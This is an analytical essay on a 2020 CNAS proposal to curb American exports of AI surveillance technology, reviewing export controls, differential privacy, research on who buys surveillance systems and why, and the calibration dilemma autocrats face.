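The scorecard was for American companies that sell abroad or receive demands from foreign governments. Frederick's example was WhatsApp, which India had asked to weaken its privacy protections so that officials could identify the senders of messages. WhatsApp would check the scorecard to see whether the Indian government combined data for political control, whether it exported surveillance systems to abusive regimes, and whether its political and legal system posed a systemic risk. In December Frederick added that an official assessment would give companies a reason to refuse such demands.

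By then she had also dropped the separate scorecard. She proposed instead that the indicators go into the State Department's annual human rights reports and the Commerce Department's guides for exporters, and that officials consult technology companies every two years. She removed two of the weaker indicators, rising investment in surveillance and government subsidies for industry, and added a country's ranking for digital rights. Using existing reports is cheaper than starting a new one, but the indicators then depend on what happens to those reports. In August 2025 the State Department issued much shorter human rights reports without the earlier sections on interference with privacy and on internet freedom, where her indicators would have fit best.

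Companies could ignore a scorecard, so Frederick also wanted the law to require human-rights checks by companies that sell surveillance products to foreign governments. The State Department had published guidance on such checks in September 2020, but it was voluntary.

She also wanted more end-use export controls, which restrict a sale because of its purpose rather than the product or the buyer. Under such a rule, a company might need a licence to sell an ordinary server if it knew that the police would use it to run a face-recognition network. American rules had mostly not covered such sales. According to Biometric Update, the United States restricted exports to China of police equipment such as restraints and helmets after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, but left the computers, networks and software that now run face recognition almost unrestricted.

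Finally, Frederick wanted the National Security Council to coordinate export controls with sanctions and investment reviews, which different departments handled case by case.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on export controls for face recognition in July 2020, two months before "The Razor's Edge" appeared, according to the bureau's account in the Federal Register (2024). That October it began to consider human rights when reviewing licence applications for all the items it controls, not only police equipment.

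The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway then announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative at the first Summit for Democracy, according to Mayer Brown's *US and International Partners Publish Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023). The initiative produced a code of conduct in March 2023, which the United States and 23 other governments endorsed. The Bureau of Industry & Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) lists six commitments, including taking human rights into account when reviewing exports and sharing information on risky trade. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted that the code was a nonbinding two-page document and questioned whether it would change American licensing.

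On the same day, however, Commerce confirmed in a final rule that human rights concerns are a valid reason to put a foreign organisation on the Entity List, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* explains. American companies need a licence to export specified items to anyone on that list. By July 2024 the bureau had added 103 entities for human rights reasons.

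That month it proposed the rule that came nearest to Frederick's request. The rule had three main parts:

- **Security agencies.** Exporters would need a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of sensitive goods and technology, to police and similar bodies in countries under American arms embargoes or listed as sponsors of terrorism. The definition included prisons, labour camps, data centres and private contractors that did such work.
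- **Face recognition.** Systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning would need a licence for many more countries. Software that only unlocks a phone or a car would not.
- **Services.** Americans would need a licence to support security agencies that the government had named on the Entity List, even if they exported no product.

The bureau would deny a licence by default where it saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. The part on security agencies depends first on the buyer, and the intended use matters mainly when officials review the application. That part covers China, but not Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, where American companies had also sold face recognition. In the bureau's 2020 inquiry, 11 of 22 comments favoured controls on users and uses over lists of products. The bureau traced the proposal to that inquiry and to a December 2022 law that widened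 its powers, and did not credit CNAS.

The face-recognition controls have probably lapsed. A summary of Commerce's 2025 regulatory agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists a proposed rule on items "controlled for crime control reasons" as withdrawn. The summary gives no rule number, but the firm had earlier dated a rule with the same description to July 2024. The bureau had other priorities by then. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, counts the reversal of a rule on AI exports, looser controls on Syria and stronger enforcement among the notable developments up to June 2026.

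The Commerce Department can still put a particular buyer on the Entity List, but it has to identify each one, and a police force can get around a listing by buying through a new contractor.

### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Frederick acknowledged that export controls might send buyers to "less values-conscious foreign competitors". They might also encourage authoritarian governments to develop and export their own technology, with weaker privacy and security. She argued that the goal should be to keep Americans from contributing to abuses, and that the United States should compete by offering products that buyers would prefer.

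The first part of her reply justifies refusing a sale even if another company will make it, but it doesn't show that the refusal will spare anyone from surveillance. That depends on whether the buyer can replace what the American company would have sold. Advanced chips, such as the American designs that Hikvision relied on, are hard to replace. Complete camera systems are easier to replace because repressive governments usually have several suppliers. The 2023 code of conduct could have removed some of the alternatives, but the original 24 governments did not include Israel or Italy, which are both home to exporters of surveillance software.

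A 2025 Associated Press investigation gives some support to the case for controls. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the investigation found that American companies "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state" and sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies. If American suppliers were that important, tighter controls years ago might have slowed the system's growth. Such controls would probably achieve less now, because Chinese companies make much of the equipment themselves.

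### Privacy-preserving technology

The second part of Frederick's reply required a better product to sell. She argued that companies had too little commercial incentive to develop privacy-preserving technology, so the government should pay for research and run contests like the National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge. The results could then become "democratic models of surveillance technology" for export. In December 2021 the American and British governments announced similar contests, though nothing indicates that the idea came from CNAS. Teams built systems to detect financial crime and forecast infections without pooling the underlying records.

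Differential privacy, one of the methods she recommended, lets an organisation publish facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about any one member. Suppose a city wants to know how many residents joined an illegal protest. Each resident flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

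If the true share of protesters is *p*, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. So if 29 percent say yes, the city can estimate the true share:

*p* = 2 × 0.29 − 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

The city still can't tell who protested. A protester says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. A protester is therefore three times as likely to say "yes". The privacy parameter is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1, and a smaller parameter means stronger protection. A "yes" raises the chance that a particular person protested from 8 percent to about 21 percent, so roughly four in five of those who say "yes" did not protest.

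This protection makes the estimate less accurate. The standard error is about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 residents, but about 9 points with 100, which is more than the 8 percent the city is trying to measure. Repeating the question also weakens the protection. If people answer it ten times, flipping the coins again each time, ten "yes" answers are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely from a protester as from a non-protester.

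Frederick described differential privacy as withholding identifying information while sharing less personal data. That is a different and weaker technique, because comparing the remaining details with another database can often reveal who a person is. Differential privacy instead adds randomness, so the published result depends very little on any one person.

This makes it a poor substitute for what many police forces want to buy. A transport department can use it to count passengers, and a health ministry can use it to follow an epidemic. But an officer checking faces against a watch list wants to identify individuals, and any randomness strong enough to protect them would also ruin the match. Federated learning, another of Frederick's recommendations, trains software on many devices without gathering their data in one place. It could protect the photographs that a company uses to train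 a face-recognition system, but the finished system would still recognise faces. Encryption does protect people from police surveillance, so the police have little reason to buy it as a replacement.

The proposal is therefore better suited to services that need statistics than to competition with Chinese police systems.

### The American model at home

Exporting surveillance technology with better safeguards still spreads surveillance. Frederick's argument makes this a serious problem, because it relies on courts, a press and public debate that an American company can't export with its cameras. The company can set the software to delete footage after 30 days, but a government that controls the system may be able to change that setting. Her best answer is that some governments will buy surveillance technology anyway, and a product with built-in limits is better than one without them.

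Others doubted that the United States had a good model to export. Sharma (2021), in *A Strategy to Blend Domestic and Foreign Policy on Responsible Digital Surveillance*, called American practice "un-democratic at best", because police forces and surveillance companies worked together under secrecy agreements and with little accountability. Sharma wanted reform at home and abroad to proceed together. Frederick had also asked for limits on federal agencies, so they disagreed mainly about how well American democracy was already working.

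A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon tested that in 2026. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

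The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

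Anthropic, like Apple in its dispute with the FBI, could go to court, and it won one of the two rulings. But the government had still penalised a company that had asked for limits on domestic surveillance. Frederick had wanted American companies to adopt rules of conduct for dealing with authoritarian governments abroad, and had looked to Congress for limits on Washington.

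## What research since 2020 shows about surveillance exports and control

Frederick's 2020 proposals rested on two beliefs that nobody had properly tested: that China was driving the spread of AI-enabled surveillance, and that the exported systems would strengthen repressive governments. Researchers have since learned a good deal about who buys these systems and when, but less about what happens after the sale.

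### Who drives the spread

Five months before "The Razor's Edge" came out, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens published findings that challenged the first belief. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), she counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese police and security platforms since 2008. She defined a platform as a system that combines cameras, criminal records and other databases in a command centre, so a city that had only bought Chinese cameras did not count. Countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to have a platform, but so were countries with a lot of crime. How democratic a country was made little difference.

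The Philippine government wanted Manila's contract for Huawei cameras to reduce crime by 15 percent and improve response times by 25 percent. A Chinese state bank agreed to lend about 94 percent of the cost. Greitens argued that American officials should adapt their warnings to each country, because the buyers were often local officials dealing with violent crime, not foreign policy experts.

CNAS's *The Future of the Digital Order* (2021), whose ten authors included Frederick and Kendall-Taylor, called China the "prime mover" in shaping the world's digital order, but also reported that buyers, including some democracies, justified Chinese technology as a way to support economic growth and social stability and to fight crime and terrorism. It suggested that Russia's methods might be easier for other autocrats to copy because they needed less advanced technology. That weakens the link between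 digital authoritarianism and AI, since a government can follow Russia's example without buying face recognition.

Paul Scharre, who had directed the original programme's technology work, told a congressional commission in *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023) that China's model was spreading "in part due to active promotion". He worried more about China's laws and norms, which he called "social software", than about its equipment. China had held training sessions on internet policy with more than thirty countries, and Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam had adopted restrictive laws soon after contact with Chinese officials. But these governments may already have wanted such laws and sought the contact for that reason. Scharre took his count of 80 countries from Greitens's research but omitted her findings on crime.

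He also told the commission that TikTok's Chinese ownership was an unacceptable risk and that Congress should give the executive branch power to deal with it. Frederick, who had by then moved to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called for a ban on the app.

### When governments buy

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected enough deals to compare two explanations for surveillance sales. Sales should follow Chinese aid and investment if Beijing's strategy drives them, or events in the buying countries if the buyers' needs do. The researchers started with the sources behind Feldstein's index, then searched for sales by every surveillance company in a large financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States.

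For the 100 largest economies, the average number of deals per buying country was:

| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much, which agrees with Feldstein. Beraja and colleagues describe autocracies and weak democracies as "more likely" to import surveillance AI relative to their imports of other advanced technology. Once the model adjusts for wealth and distance, the two groups are about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from any given supplier.

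By the same kind of comparison, an autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China, while the difference for American sales was close to zero.

The timing of purchases suggests that demand from buyers drives the exports. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in political unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in purchases of other advanced Chinese technology. Chinese construction and investment did not increase in years of unrest either, and countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI. The data could not test for hidden subsidies, which may still explain why the buyers chose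 China.

The lowest of these estimates is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the others barely are. The measure of unrest is also very broad, counting investigations and public disapproval along with protests and violence, and yearly figures can't show whether the unrest or the contract came first. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if Beijing alone decides when to sell.

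Researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies mapped smart-city surveillance in 11 African countries and found Chinese suppliers in all of them, the South China Morning Post reported in 2026. Governments had presented the systems as a public-safety measure, then frequently used them against opponents and activists where the law provided little oversight. The same cameras can track both criminals and protesters, so this need not contradict Greitens's finding about crime.

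### What happens after the sale

A purchase during unrest shows what a government hoped to get from the technology, but not whether it got it. The most detailed evidence on results comes from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had awarded to face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

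The effect of those purchases is harder to measure. Police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether protests happen but is outside police control. They estimated which weather conditions favoured unrest and found that those conditions led to less of it where the police already had more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together cut it by at least half. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places.

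Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Frederick and Kendall-Taylor had both argued from examples that software saves a police force labour, and this is the first measurement to support that claim.

Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a police force owns is not random, and a force that bought a lot of it may have tightened its control in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues could check only some of these other changes. Adjusting for police hiring left the result almost unchanged. In two of the four versions of the main test, the estimate narrowly misses the 5 percent standard for statistical significance. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

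In the same study, companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, for commercial customers as well as for the government. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression at home can therefore produce competitive exporters without any official plan to spread a political model.

Few countries have China's police or party organisation, so an effect in China may not carry over to buyers abroad. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2025) studied countries that received technology from Huawei. They used generalised synthetic control, a method that draws on countries without a transfer to estimate how repression in a recipient would have developed without one, and compared that estimate with what happened. The result depended on a country's existing institutions, with digital repression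 rising in autocracies but not systematically in democracies.

According to Stanford CDDRL's research summary *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, democracies whose elected leaders had weakened institutions and civil society seemed more likely than other democracies to shut down the internet or monitor the media. India is the main example. Even weak democracies were unlikely to use Huawei's technology to block websites or arrest people for what they did online.

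Carter and Carter's findings are good support for Frederick's view that institutions determine what a government does with surveillance technology, and for her attention to the swing states. They are weaker support for her fears about AI, because Huawei's main business is telecommunications and the study measured internet shutdowns, filtering, monitoring and arrests for online content. Neither this study nor the 2020 V-Dem study shows what effect exported face recognition has.

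Beraja and colleagues' trade data cover face recognition but can't show whether buying it weakens democracy. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later had less free and fair elections. The pattern was similar but less clear for those that bought American systems. Beraja and colleagues don't attribute this to the technology, because a government seeking more control may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same effort. They also report that only 1 of the 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter ones. With so few countries, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

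### The calibration dilemma

Software that predicts who will cause trouble scores people, and officials must choose the score at which they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A high threshold lets more opponents escape, while a low one catches more innocent people and may turn them against the government.

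Invented numbers show how hard the choice becomes when opponents are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region of 10 million organise protests:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers caught | 99 percent | 70 percent |
| Share of everyone else wrongly flagged | 1 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Organisers found | 990 | 700 |
| Organisers missed | 10 | 300 |
| Others flagged | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |
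| Organisers among those flagged | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 8 |

At the low threshold, the system correctly classifies 99 percent of organisers and 99 percent of everyone else. But innocent people outnumber organisers by about 10,000 to one, so it flags about 100 innocent people for every organiser.

Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it can't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. They expect governments to alternate between tightening settings at sensitive moments and abruptly loosening them when people object, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

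One example is the end of China's "zero-Covid" policy. Local officials had enforced strict controls for nearly three years when protests broke out across the country in November 2022. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules.

The episode shows that very broad controls can provoke a backlash and that people find ways around censorship. It is a weaker example of calibration, because officials had justified the lockdowns as a way to stop a virus and did not set their severity using a system that predicts dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain, which gave Beijing other reasons to change course.

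How much the dilemma limits a government depends on how much false alarms harm it. The camps in Xinjiang show that the authorities there were willing to punish innocent people on a huge scale. Elsewhere, police can treat the software's list as a first step and discard most of the 100,000 names after a second check. They can also match a photograph from a protest with an identity card without predicting anything.

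Surveillance may also control people through fear even when it is inaccurate. If people believe the state sees everything, a wrongful arrest may frighten them as much as a correct one. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that surveillance can silence people, at least in the short run, and they want democracy activists to expose the "panopticon bluff", the false impression that the state misses nothing. Frederick's similar argument in 2020 implied that dummy cameras might work almost as well as real ones. Beraja and colleagues found some evidence against that in Chinese data, where police AI reduced later unrest but police cameras alone did not. This suggests that the appearance of surveillance was not enough, though people may have feared the AI more for its reputation than for its accuracy.

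### CNAS returns to the subject in 2025

Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025), in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, brought CNAS back to Chinese technology exports after 18 months of research and more than 40 interviews. China launched the Digital Silk Road in 2015 as the digital arm of its Belt and Road Initiative. The project produced studies of four countries, and their smart-city markets look less like a Chinese takeover than the 2020 reports might lead one to expect:

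- **Brazil.** Cities often buy through local companies that mix suppliers. One surveillance company in São Paulo used Chinese hardware with American chips and AI software.
- **Indonesia.** Huawei worked on a "safe city" project in Bandung, while Google and IBM worked on Jakarta's smart-city programme.
- **Kenya.** Huawei claimed that its system had cut crime by nearly half in 2015. Police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa.
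- **Saudi Arabia.** Huawei and the American company Oracle both worked on Neom, a planned new city, and the government was turning to American companies for advanced AI chips.

Chilukuri and Scanlon describe the Digital Silk Road as "state enabled" more than state directed. They found no detailed official plan, and Chinese companies have rarely advertised their links to the initiative since a backlash abroad. Their account partly settles the dispute over supply and demand, since Beijing helps make the systems cheap and foreign governments buy them for their own reasons.

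They therefore reject any attempt to stop all Chinese technology, which they call "neither realistic nor desirable". China is the largest trading partner of most countries, and much of what it sells is harmless. They want the United States to focus on important countries and on six technologies, including smart cities. They also write that a technology's political effect depends on how governments use and regulate it.

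They are sometimes less careful. They say a 2025 University of Southern California study, evidently Carter and Carter's, shows that Chinese technology transfers "directly enable digital repression", but omit that the effect depended on existing institutions. They note that Freedom House rates 71 percent of the countries importing Huawei's Safe City system "partly free" or "not free", but well over half of all countries have one of those ratings. They also repeat the story of Zimbabwe's face data as settled fact.

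Chilukuri and Scanlon's smart-city proposal builds on President Trump's July 2025 order, which set up a programme to export packages of American AI. They want the programme to prioritise smart-city systems that respect democratic values. American companies already sell many of the parts, but no American or allied supplier offers a complete package to match the Chinese ones, which often come with state loans. To help with financing, they would raise the lending limit of the US International Development Finance Corporation from $60 billion to $240 billion. In 2021, CNAS researchers had also wanted to support alternatives to Huawei's Safe City.

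In the 2025 report, Chilukuri and Scanlon share Frederick's interest in swing states and her belief that democracies need a better product to sell, but their purpose is different. Frederick began with people's rights and asked for limits on American agencies and exporters as well as on China. Chilukuri and Scanlon treat the spread of authoritarian methods as one of four concerns, alongside lost sales, spying and sabotage, and China's technological progress. Their recommendations mostly concern strategy, finance and diplomacy, and do not include a national privacy law or human-rights checks on exporters.

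The change matters most in a country like Saudi Arabia. Replacing Huawei there would help American companies and might protect data from Beijing, but it would not create the independent courts that Frederick's argument relies on. The proposal offers more to people in Brazil, which has such courts.
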